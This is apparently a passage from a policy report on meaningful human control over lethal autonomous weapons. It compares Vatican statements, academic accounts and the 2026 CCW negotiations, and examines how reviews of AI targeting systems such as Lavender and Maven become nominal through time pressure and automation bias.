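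The 2015 paper comes closest to describing who should exercise control. In it, the Holy See praised the officer or soldier who is "seriously formed" in humanitarian law and sensitive to human values, and who can therefore make war less barbaric. None of the texts in the table sets a rank or a standard of training, or limits how many weapons one person may control. They also don't address whether several people may share control, with one checking the target, another approving the strike and a third able to call it off.

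The texts are clearer about which decision people must keep, namely the decision to use lethal force. In paragraph 198, Leo extends the rule to "otherwise irreversible" decisions. The 2015 paper mentions selecting targets separately from deciding to shoot, and describes removing people from either as troubling. The encyclical's sentence on control is less specific because it refers only to the use of force. Under that wording alone, a government could say that its software only selects targets and that its officers decide whether to use force.

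The popes also do not say how much one decision may cover. An officer might approve each target, or approve a wave of fifty drones once and let them choose the targets. Article 36 addressed this in 2013 by asking for control over individual attacks. The Vatican texts contain no such requirement, although Leo's argument about conscience and recognizing the victim as a person makes little sense if one approval can cover fifty unknown people.

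The 2016 paper requires that people be able to switch off the autonomous mode at any time, and the word "consistent" in the peace message suggests that oversight should be continuous. In *Why 'human control' over AI-powered killer robots is harder than it sounds*, published on the website Global Catholic, Balthasar (2026) argues that oversight must cover a system's entire lifecycle, not just the moment of attack. This makes sense because by the time an officer sees a target on his screen, other people have already chosen the training data, the error rate they will tolerate and the layout of the screen.

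Leo's list of designers, trainers, authorisers and users fits this view. But a government could use the same view to argue that it exercised control when it designed and tested the weapon, and so needs none during the attack. Leo rules out that argument by requiring that the decision to use lethal force "remain" under human control. On his wording, careful design is necessary but cannot replace a human decision at the time of the attack.

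### Knowing enough to decide

The 2016 working paper, in de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi, is the most demanding on what people must know. According to the paper, control of a robot with some autonomy can be significant if three conditions hold:

1. A person supervises the robot and can disable its autonomous mode at any time.
2. People know the environment perfectly: its boundaries, everyone and everything in it, and all the events likely to happen there.
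3. People know all the robot's possible behaviours well.

The paper illustrates the danger with an unarmed robot that repairs a nuclear power plant. People know where the robot is because the plant has a well-marked perimeter, but they do not know what the robot will do there if it can reprogram itself.

Hardly any battlefield would meet the second condition, because enemies do all they can to hide what is there. A gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea might come close to meeting it, but an autonomous weapon searching for vehicles on land would almost always fail to. This may not have mattered for the paper's purpose, which was to support a ban, but the conditions are too strict to serve as rules for the weapons that the Holy See now wants to regulate.

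The Holy See has also worried about what people don't know about the software. Its August 2021 statement on swarms, quoted by Catholic Review, warned that drones without "any direct human supervision" could misidentify targets because of bias from a limited set of data. For example, a program that learned to recognise rocket launchers from photographs taken mostly in deserts could rely on the sand as much as on the launcher, and nobody would find out until the army used it in a forest.

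The encyclical addresses knowledge in its ban on opaque processes and its use of the word "self-aware". In ordinary English, a self-aware officer knows that she is about to kill someone and will have to answer for it, but she may still be wrong about the target. An informed officer has the facts about the target but may treat the strike as paperwork. Good control requires an officer to be both, so it would help if the Vatican used "self-aware" and "informed" together.

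The November 2026 working paper has a part on human agency. According to PCh24.pl, the Holy See wants technical support to stay subordinate to human judgement, wants specific people to answer for the decisions, and repeats Leo's criterion about speed.

The paper's warning about relying too much on automated assessments goes further than the earlier texts, which are mostly about machines that escape human control. It applies when a person is still in the loop and the machine works as its makers intended, but the person has stopped thinking for himself. "Agency" suits this problem better than "control", because an officer who can switch the machine off has control over it, but has no reason to use the switch if he never forms his own view of the target.

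PCh24.pl mentions no safeguard to go with the warning, such as a minimum time for each target, a second source of evidence or a daily limit on approvals. Psychologists have studied for decades how people use automated advice, so the Holy See would have research to draw on.

### The freedom to refuse

The word "effective" implies a right to reject what a machine recommends, since a person who cannot say no has no effect on the outcome, but none of the popes' wordings mentions that right. Antoine Abi Ghanem and Stefano Saldi, two members of the Holy See's Geneva mission, make the clearest statement on refusal in their editorial to de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume. They write that no political or military decision-maker may be "obliged to accept the results" of machine actions that he would not have consented to in conscience. They also ask who in the chain of command could oppose a machine's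 "decisions", and whether junior soldiers would have to follow a robot's directives.

Lambert answers part of this in the same volume, arguing that a machine may advise a commander but never impose a course of action on him. In practice, the difference between advising and imposing can be small. Suppose an officer rejects a target that the software scored at 95%, and the targeted man later kills ten soldiers. If the officer's superiors blame him for ignoring the software, his colleagues will accept its next recommendation, although no rule obliges them to.

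The Second Vatican Council condemned orders to commit atrocities, said that blind obedience does not excuse those who carry them out, and praised people who openly resist. This teaching could help, but it is about orders from human superiors. The Vatican's texts on autonomous weapons do not extend it to an officer who doubts a machine's output but cannot prove it wrong, which is a far more common situation than an order to commit an atrocity.

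The Vatican texts are most precise about one part of human control, which is who must answer for an attack afterwards. Pope Leo describes a chain of responsibility that runs from the designer to the user. The texts are least precise about the officer's freedom to prevent the attack.

### Lambert's direct and indirect supervision

Lambert gives a more detailed account of supervision in his essay for de La Rochefoucauld and Saldi's volume, which the Caritas in Veritate Foundation published in 2017. The essay is a commissioned study, not an official definition. The mission staff's editorial recommends his distinctions for clarifying what "meaningful" supervision is, but the popes have not adopted them.

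In direct supervision, a person steers the machine while it acts, or watches it steer itself and can step in. Indirect supervision consists of the limits people set beforehand and their control over the machine's program and what it learns from. Lambert classifies a robot by whether people take part in its programming, its piloting, the supervision of its piloting, and its learning.

Lambert holds that significant supervision must be at least "strong", which requires more than being able to stop the machine. Suppose an operator is watching a patrol drone that flies itself, and she can call it back. Lambert calls the supervision strong if people also control the drone's program and its learning. The supervision is weak if the drone rewrites its program or keeps learning by itself during the flight, because nobody could have foreseen its next move.

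If nobody is watching the drone but people fixed its program and its learning in advance, Lambert calls it autonomous but not innovative. He compares such machines to a tossed coin, which can land on only two sides, though nobody knows which will come up. The operators can likewise know everything the drone might do and how probable each action is, without knowing what it will do in a particular place.

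His firmest prohibition covers only innovative weapons. For lethal machines in general, he calls the absence of any supervision "extremely problematic", which is milder than the "absolute human supervision" of the Holy See's 2015 paper. But at the end of the essay he writes that people cannot delegate vital decisions to objects, and that LAWS violate this requirement. On that view, an unsupervised drone that kills people is unacceptable however predictable it is, and the distinction between innovative and other weapons matters much less.

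The comparison with a coin also fits badly with current software. A neural network for recognising targets usually stops learning before the army deploys it, and people chose its training data, so it may count as strongly supervised. Yet nobody can list what it will do with every possible image. Its makers know only how often it was right in tests. Lambert accepts statistical knowledge of a machine's behaviour, but the statistics are reliable only if conditions on the battlefield resemble those in the tests, and they may not.

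Lambert is more convincing about the limits of direct supervision. A drone that dives at 30 metres per second from 150 metres away hits its target in five seconds, so the operator has five seconds to notice the dive, see that the target is wrong and send the order to stop. An operator who can't do this in time is still "on the loop" in Lambert's scheme, although in practice she is out of it. Lambert writes that supervision can become "a posteriori observation", in which the operator merely watches the damage, and he calls such supervision a "lure", probably from the French *leurre*, a decoy or illusion.

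### The ICRC's limits on use

The ICRC approaches human control through limits on the weapon. Its October 2025 position would restrict an autonomous weapon's targets and the area, duration and scale of its use. Such weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radar stations. The limit on scale concerns how much force the weapon may use, for example how many vehicles it may attack before someone has to decide again.

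These limits on search time and area create control by keeping the commander's knowledge up to date. Suppose he has checked a valley and found only enemy tanks, but civilian vehicles drive in at random, one every twenty minutes on average. The chance that at least one arrives while his drone is searching is about 39% if the search lasts ten minutes and over 99% if it lasts two hours. A larger search area also gives him more ground to check. A drone that may search within two kilometres of a point covers about 12.6 square kilometres, and doubling that distance to four kilometres quadruples the area to about 50.

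Even a short mission may last long enough to put civilians at risk. In the example, there is a 39% chance of a civilian arriving, so the commander would need someone to watch the road or software that reliably ignores cars. This is one reason the ICRC also asks for human supervision.

The Holy See's 2016 condition about the environment has the same purpose as the ICRC's limits, but it requires perfect knowledge, while the limits make good knowledge possible. The limits are also easier to put into a treaty, because an investigator can check from a drone's settings whether it was allowed to search for ten minutes or ten hours, but cannot check whether an officer was self-aware.

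For the same reason, the limits cover only part of what the Vatican means by control. A commander could set the area and the time correctly out of habit, without thinking about whom he might kill. An officer who approves targets from a list could also stay within the limits, approving only brief strikes that are each confined to one building, without knowing why the building is on the list.

### Tracking and tracing

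The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, of Delft University of Technology, offered a general theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They built on work by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people control their own actions. For Fischer and Ravizza, a person is in control if the process that leads her to act responds to reasons and is her own. Someone with a compulsion to steal, who would do it even with a policeman watching, does not respond to reasons. If a scientist secretly implants a device in someone's brain that makes her act sensibly, her behaviour responds to reasons, but the process behind it is not her own.

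Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied both ideas to people and machines working together. Their tracking condition requires the whole system to respond to the relevant people's moral reasons and to the facts that bear on those reasons. One can test this by imagining different facts. If a crowded bus turned onto the bridge, the people in charge would have a reason to hold fire. A system that would attack anyway fails the condition, even if no bus comes that day.

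The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold him responsible for its effects. An army can fail this condition even if its people are competent. The engineer may know the software's weaknesses but not how the army will use it, while the officer may know the mission but have seen only a sales presentation on the software.

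Tracing resembles the "self-aware and responsible" control in Leo XIV's encyclical, but it also requires understanding the machine. The officer in the second example doesn't understand it, though he may be conscious of his duty and ready to answer for the strike. Leo also requires that people be able to retrace a decision. Investigators can do that afterwards from good records, but tracing requires someone to have understood the system before it acted.

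The Vatican texts have less of an equivalent for tracking. Leo's criterion about civilians comes closest, because it concerns what the system does and not only what people think and feel. Instilling the values he wants in artificial systems would also make those systems better at tracking, but he offers this as a help to human conscience, not as part of human control.

The two accounts disagree outright on one kind of case. Suppose an autonomous drone reliably held fire whenever a decent commander would have, and the commander who launched it understood both the drone and his own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions would allow this to count as meaningful human control, even though no one approved the attack. They doubted that weapons technology could yet respond properly to necessity, distinction and proportionality. Leo would object even if it could, because nobody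 used his conscience to decide on this killing.

Leo and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree more about a gunner who fires at whatever his screen marks. The gunner pulls the trigger himself, but he fails their tracking condition because he would also have fired if the screen had marked a school bus. Leo's wording suggests the same conclusion, since control by someone who never questions the screen is hardly "effective". But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven supply a test that an army could run in training, by marking some wrong targets on purpose and counting how many the gunner refuses.

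## What states have agreed on human control

The governments meeting in Geneva have agreed that lethal autonomous weapons systems need human judgement and some form of control. They have not agreed that a person must decide on each attack, and nothing they have agreed is binding.

The GGE adopted its conclusions by consensus on Friday 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records that the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, gave that date when he presented the conclusions the following week. Some accounts give 3 September, probably because he circulated a revised draft that day, which UNODA (2026) lists among the meeting's documents.

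### The September text

Paragraph 25, which EJIL:Talk! quotes in full, defines a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components that "is capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by its operator. The engagement must happen "in a way that results in loss of life". That phrase brings lethality back into the definition, after in den Bosch had removed an earlier passage about it from the draft.

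According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch said shortly before the adoption that the group understood the paragraph to classify systems by what they can do, whatever their makers designed them for. On that reading, an army cannot take a weapon out of the definition by changing a software setting. A drone that can find and attack a tank by itself is a LAWS even if its operators always leave it in the mode that waits for their approval. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles is also a LAWS if it could shoot down a crewed aircraft by itself.

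The lawyer Aurel Sari, writing on EJIL:Talk!, thinks the definition may be too broad. Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon. They would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The adopted wording requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, different sensors may find the target on different days, so nobody can say in advance which components make up the weapon system. In den Bosch replied to such worries that the new wording meant the same as the old.

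Sari's point could matter for decision-support systems. A program that ranks targets for an officer's approval might count as part of a LAWS merely because an army could connect it to armed drones.

The French delegation said at the preparatory meeting that the text confirmed the two-tier approach. The prohibitions add little to existing law, at least in the GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft. One rules out weapons whose effects people cannot limit as humanitarian law requires. Another bans using LAWS to attack civilians, which is already illegal with any weapon.

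Another paragraph of that draft went further. It would have required states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer LAWS that nobody could use lawfully, and to destroy any they kept for training once they no longer needed them. The ban would have applied from production onward, before a commander had to judge the weapons. In den Bosch removed the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion.

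According to in den Bosch's summary, the adopted text's provisions for weapons that remain lawful include a requirement of control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and measures on accountability. The draft that delegates debated in the final week named some ways of exercising control, such as limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of an operation. These are broadly the ICRC's limits. The draft gives no numbers for them, so a government could comply with a search area of one square kilometre or a thousand.

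Delegates also disagreed about whether the measures were mandatory. The ICRC wanted all of them to apply to every autonomous weapon, with only the details varying. Israel and Canada regarded them as tools that a state might use where appropriate, while Pakistan objected to letting states choose among them. In den Bosch proposed an introductory sentence that made the measures neither mandatory nor optional, which Norway's delegate called "quite clever".

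### The order of the words

The chair's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" rather than the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reported that delegates were already arguing in September 2025 about what the chair's phrase meant. The wording changed in the final week, and the adopted text refers to "control and human judgement". UNODA's programme for that week includes a side event on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

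The new word order matters because "human" no longer clearly describes "control", as it did in "human judgement and control". In "control and human judgement", the control might be code that keeps a drone inside a certain area. According to a United Nations transcript, Pakistan's delegate warned that this wording invited the idea of a machine controlling itself. He pointed out that people set the area, limit the duration and keep the ability to switch the weapon off, and that "there is no other actor" to do so.

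Israel supported the change because the old phrase could suggest that someone must keep control of a weapon while it operates. Its delegate argued that people can also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its parameters, plan the mission and decide to activate it. The British delegate said that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. She said that a person judges what effects to expect from an attack, and the controls then implement that judgement.

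Singapore argued that when missiles are seconds away, a person has no time to intervene in what an air-defence system does, so a duty of constant control would effectively ban the system's automatic mode. Norway answered that "human judgement and control" had never meant constant direct control, and that the draft had made this clear. Its delegate was sceptical of reversing the phrase, which he described as "already a major concession". He argued that machines were taking over tasks that people used to perform, and that the text ought to protect the human part.

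Some governments also feared that any new phrase about control would become a new legal standard. Israel insisted that control and judgement were possible means of complying with humanitarian law, not a separate rule. The word "meaningful" would have added to these governments' fears, because a court could ask whether an officer's control had been meaningful even if he had broken no existing rule, and he could not find the answer in any treaty.

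A less visible dispute, with larger consequences, was over whether judging an attack beforehand is enough. The draft allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from an attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with humanitarian law. Under this wording, a commander who determined at noon that a drone's attack on a bridge would be lawful would have met the requirement even if a crowded bus drove onto the bridge ten minutes later, before the strike. Pakistan and Norway objected for that reason. Ireland proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement while the weapon operates, so the commander would need some way to call off the drone.

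The draft conflated care with capacity. Pakistan's delegate said that care is a standard of conduct, whereas capacity is an ability to act. A commander who took great care before a launch may still be unable to intervene after it. Israel, by contrast, wanted to delete the reference to a human determination altogether, arguing that existing law does not require one for each use.

The ICRC took a position between the two sides. It agreed that humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but held that people must control the weapon's effects in each attack. An unattended drone could meet this standard if its operators had limited it tightly enough. That would not satisfy Leo XIV if the drone chose whom to kill, because he holds that people must make that decision as well as limit the damage.

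The adopted text was closer to Israel's position than to Ireland's. Italy's delegate noted that it allows people to exercise control "directly or indirectly". Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the references to control and human judgement created no standard beyond existing law and did not require constant direct control. Panama complained afterwards that the text no longer included ethical considerations or guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice. Austria said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

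Russia wants each state to choose its own forms of control, and the United States has long preferred "judgement" to "control", yet both accepted a text under which LAWS need human judgement and control. A government that accepted this text would contradict it by deploying a weapon with no human limits. The South Korean weekly 한겨레21 was therefore a little too harsh in concluding, in *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), that three years of talks had ended with the safeguards removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report from the talks understated delegations' progress, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

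### How the text compares with the Holy See's demands

The widest gap between the Holy See and the GGE is over weapons that target people. The Holy See wants to ban them, but the GGE adopted no such ban. Its prohibitions protect civilians, so a drone may still attack soldiers if it can distinguish them from civilians and its use is otherwise lawful. In the final week, the ICRC asked delegates to restore a smaller restriction from an earlier draft, which limited targets to objects that are military by nature. This would rule out attacks on a house that soldiers were using, because by the time the drone arrives, the soldiers may have left and a family may have returned.

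States came closer to the Holy See on predictability. According to in den Bosch, the measures on risk are based on people being able to understand how a LAWS will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. He had softened this requirement on 3 September, explaining that it is difficult to ensure that people understand a system, but possible to ensure that it can be understood. An army could meet the softer requirement by providing a good manual, even if the officer never read it, while Leo's "self-aware" control would require the officer to have read it.

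Campaigners wanted a more detailed text. Responding to the March draft, Stop Killer Robots argued that people can adequately understand a weapon's effects only if the weapon is predictable, reliable and traceable. Armenia, though, welcomed the September draft's safeguards on reliability and bias. The Holy See had warned about bias in a 2021 statement.

States agreed less on traceability, Leo's requirement that armies be able to reconstruct how they reached a decision. In den Bosch's summary mentions accountability but not traceability, and France listed accountability in practice among the subjects experts still had to work out. Türkiye also recorded its understanding that nothing in the report obliges a state to share source code or training data. An outside investigator might therefore learn who launched a drone and when, but not why its software misidentified a bread van as a rocket launcher.

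The two sides agree on the principle of human responsibility. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) welcomed the March draft's statement that nobody can transfer responsibility and accountability to machines, and Armenia praised the September draft for keeping a responsible human chain of command. Leo's chain of responsibility is longer because it starts with the people who design and train the system, many of whom work for companies and are outside any chain of command.

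None of this is binding. France pointed out during the drafting that the text was not a treaty and that the group had no mandate to negotiate one. Türkiye, which has not joined the first Additional Protocol, stated for the record that even the word "must" applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. The GGE's conclusions did not deliver the moratorium or the treaty that the Holy See had asked for.

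### Who wanted negotiations

When governments set out their positions on a treaty at the preparatory meeting in September, Russia's delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. He said that autonomous weapons could even reduce the harm that humanitarian law is meant to prevent. He called human control important but wanted states to decide its form. He thought the next GGE should remain "a forum for discussions".

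The United States was more encouraging in tone. Its delegate praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, then asked for a mandate lasting several years, with more sessions and subgroups for legal and technical questions. States could also voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. This work would postpone a treaty that Washington does not want, but some of it is necessary. Delegates still disagree, for example, about when a software update requires a new legal review.

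India favoured further deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology. China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept. South Africa wanted a clear mandate to negotiate, and Austria said another round of deliberation would not settle any question the experts had left open. Switzerland also wanted a binding instrument, but would accept one that combined legal duties with political commitments.

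The number of governments in favour of a treaty depends on what counts as support. In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, called the GGE's draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. By 4 September 2026 more than 70 states had taken that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 parties to the CCW among them. Halfway through the review conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument of some kind (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

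The 163 votes for the General Assembly's October resolution are a weaker sign of support for a treaty. A government can vote for a resolution on autonomous weapons without committing to negotiate, and can want a treaty without accepting the GGE's text as the starting point. The lower totals come from a campaign that wants a treaty, but they rest on governments' public statements, which anyone can check.

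### The review conference

The conference began badly on Monday 16 November, when Russia blocked the agenda. Delegates then took up the proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, which a clear majority supported. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a report by the *Guardian*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed after that:

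| Time | What states would do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | Either "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" either a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
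| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

By two in the morning, the supporters of a treaty had given up on making it legally binding. They still sought a commitment to negotiate and a promise that the result would include some prohibition, but Russia reportedly objected to both. Its head of delegation is said to have had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. The conference ended just before five.

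Løvold, whose newsletter is published by the pro-treaty group Lex International, also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text earlier in the week. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) names Israel as a third opponent of binding rules. The decisive talks took place behind closed doors, so these accounts depend partly on what delegates said in the corridors. They are most specific about Russia. It is unknown whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock wording, because once Russia refused, the United States never had to state its position.

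Experts will keep working on the document until 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026). Any party can block that recommendation too. Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

In September, Panama had mentioned another route under Article 8 of the CCW, which requires the UN to convene a conference on a new protocol if a majority of the parties asks for one. A majority of the 128 parties is 65, and Stop Killer Robots counted 66 states as ready to negotiate. The Holy See's request would count as much as any other party's. However, being ready to negotiate in Geneva does not commit a government to requesting a conference. The conference would probably also work by consensus, so it might start negotiations that it could not finish.

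The remaining possibility is a treaty made outside the CCW. Løvold thinks governments serious about protecting people will have to go elsewhere. But South Africa, which wants a treaty, warned in September against moving the talks, as did South Korea and India. The Holy See might still have a vote outside the CCW. It voted at the 2017 UN conference that adopted the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and was among the first to ratify it. No country with nuclear weapons has joined that treaty, and the countries whose armies are building autonomous weapons could likewise stay out of a treaty made outside the CCW.

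### Evidence of Vatican influence

Many delegations want what the Holy See wants, but this doesn't show that the Holy See influenced them. There is little sign of better evidence, such as a delegation citing the Holy See or a phrase appearing in a draft after the Holy See had proposed it. UNODA's list of working papers for the GGE's 2026 sessions includes papers by Egypt, Türkiye, the ICRC and the Human Flag Association, but none by the Holy See. The Holy See's working paper came out in November, more than two months after the GGE had finished.

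Delegates who used moral language in September tended to attribute it to others. Panama spoke of a dangerous "moral red line" during the drafting and credited the idea to Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric. Austria cited the same two people at the preparatory meeting. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, did too, according to a UN transcript of the meeting's opening.

States agreed in 2019 that accountability cannot pass to machines. This is one of the GGE's eleven guiding principles, and India's ambassador pointed out that the GGE's draft of March 2026 builds on them. The draft's passage on responsibility contains almost the same idea as the Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, which called it unworthy of people to transfer responsibility to a machine. Since the 2019 principle came before the note, the Vatican is at least as likely to have borrowed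 the idea from the diplomats as the other way round.

The case that the Holy See influenced the text's two-tier structure is slightly stronger. In den Bosch described his first draft as a synthesis of what states had proposed at the GGE's first session of 2024, and Archbishop Balestrero had asked for "prohibition and regulation" at that session. But the proposal was already popular. The ICRC had recommended the same structure three years earlier, and Guterres had endorsed it before the session began.

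Of the seven countries that wanted a treaty within a year, all but New Zealand have a Catholic majority or had one until recently. Catholic opinion may have made it easier for their governments to take this position, but their long record of opposing other weapons explains it at least as well. Austria, Brazil, Ireland and Mexico helped bring about the treaty against nuclear weapons, and in 1995 Belgium became the first country to outlaw anti-personnel mines.

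A pope can also influence governments through voters, bishops and private audiences, which transcripts from Geneva don't record. Through these channels, Leo's appeal of 30 October may have influenced some of the governments that backed a treaty in November. It did not change the positions of Russia and the United States, the two that mattered most, which came to the conference with the same objections to binding rules that they had held in March.

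## How human control becomes nominal

Human control is nominal when someone formally approves or supervises an attack but lacks the time, information, understanding or freedom to refuse it. The Holy See touched on this problem in its November 2026 working paper when it warned about relying too much on automated assessments. Most of the evidence comes from decision-support systems, which armies already use on a large scale.

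### Too little time: the reports on Lavender

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that the Israeli army used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham reported that Lavender had listed about 37,000 people and that the army knew it was right only about 90% of the time (Fortune, 2024). According to the extract in Longreads (2024), officers did not have to check why the software had marked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. Opinio Juris' *Lavender Unveiled* (2024) quotes him as saying he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

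He used the 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was there by mistake, so this check caught some errors, but it could not catch a man listed by mistake, such as one who had been given a militant's old phone.

The same officer said he checked dozens of targets a day. Fifty targets at 20 seconds each take about seventeen minutes, so a lack of time cannot fully explain such brief checks. The army had asked him to check very little. Even an hour per target would not have improved his checks if he had still looked only at the person's sex.

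The Israeli army denied the account. It told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that the army used no artificial intelligence that identified militants or tried to predict who was one. It said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures required a separate assessment of the expected civilian harm.

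In December 2024 the Washington Post published its own investigation, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Three people familiar with the army's systems told the Post that Lavender scored each person on how likely he was to be a militant. This contradicts the army's denial that it tried to predict who was a militant. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or from Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours. But one source said that at certain times analysts only had to confirm that the target was male, and a soldier said that some poorly trained troops had attacked people without checking Lavender's predictions.

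*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) calls the 20-second claim "likely incorrect" in a footnote that cites the Post. The Post found that many checks took longer than 20 seconds, but also that some were as superficial as +972's source had described, so its findings don't support so firm a verdict. The army's denial is mostly about what its rules required, while the officers described what people did, so both could be accurate on that point. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot settle such claims without full access to the army's systems.

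### Too many recommendations

Software can also produce targets faster than people can consider them. According to the NZ Herald, Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli army, said that analysts used to find 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel generated 100 a day. Yossi Sariel, who commanded the intelligence unit behind these systems, had written before the war that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in choosing targets, but part of that bottleneck was the work of checking them.

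The United States has used similar software, the Maven Smart System, in its war with Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Former officials told O'Connor that the people behind the systems may be unable to keep up. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports of about 5,000 targets in 96 hours, or 52 an hour, and of a Pentagon ambition to generate up to 1,000 an hour.

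Giving each of those 1,000 targets five minutes of one officer's attention would require 84 officers at any moment. An army could provide them, but part of Maven's appeal is that it saves staff. Kahn and colleagues note that twenty people using it matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. An army that hired enough reviewers to consider every target properly would give up some of that saving.

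### An invented example

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that an officer reviews one recommendation every 20 seconds, or 180 an hour, which is much faster than the officer in +972's report worked. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, he sees 18 wrong ones an hour. If he catches a third of these, he approves the other 12.

His review reduces the error rate somewhat. If he also approves all 162 correct recommendations, about 7% of the targets he approves are wrong, compared with 10% of those the software proposed. But the army would be mistaken to treat his approval as proof that a target is lawful.

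If he takes two minutes for each recommendation, he reviews 30 an hour, of which three are wrong. Even if he is no better at spotting mistakes, he approves two wrong targets an hour instead of 12, because he approves fewer targets overall. An army that still wants 180 reviews an hour will assign six officers, and the number of wrong targets they approve will then depend on how much the extra time improves their judgment. The table compares four ways of reviewing the same 180 recommendations.

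| Time for each | What the officers see | Officers needed | Wrong targets caught | Wrong targets approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The software's summary | 1 | 6 of 18 | 12 |
| 2 minutes | The software's summary | 6 | 9 of 18 | 9 |
| 20 seconds | The summary and a warning from an independent source | 1 | 12 of 18 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | The summary and full independent evidence | 6 | 15 of 18 | 3 |

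In this example, one officer with a good independent warning does better than six officers who spend longer on the software's own summary. Other numbers could change that order, but the reason for it is general. Extra time helps when officers have something to check the recommendation against. If the summary omits that a building is a school, they can't discover this by reading the summary more slowly.

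More checking may also make officers so cautious that they refuse correct recommendations, an effect the table leaves out. If they refuse one in ten of the 162, the army loses 16 lawful targets an hour, some of which may be rocket launchers about to fire on a town.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. It can lead someone to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an officer might approve a strike on a building because no warning about civilians appeared on the screen.

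In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how students used an automated aid in a simulated flying task. All the students had accurate instruments, and some also had an aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with 3% for those without it. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though their instruments contradicted it.

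More accurate machines can make people less careful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more such errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Rare mistakes are also easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and others, people searching cluttered images for tools missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did.

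Better software might therefore help less than expected. Suppose the error rate in the invented example falls from 10% to 5%, so that the officer sees nine wrong recommendations an hour instead of 18. If he still caught a third of them, he would approve six an hour, down from 12. But if he has become so used to correct recommendations that he catches only one, he would approve eight, and a third of the expected improvement would be lost.

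*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports what is probably the largest experiment with a military task. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants then received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

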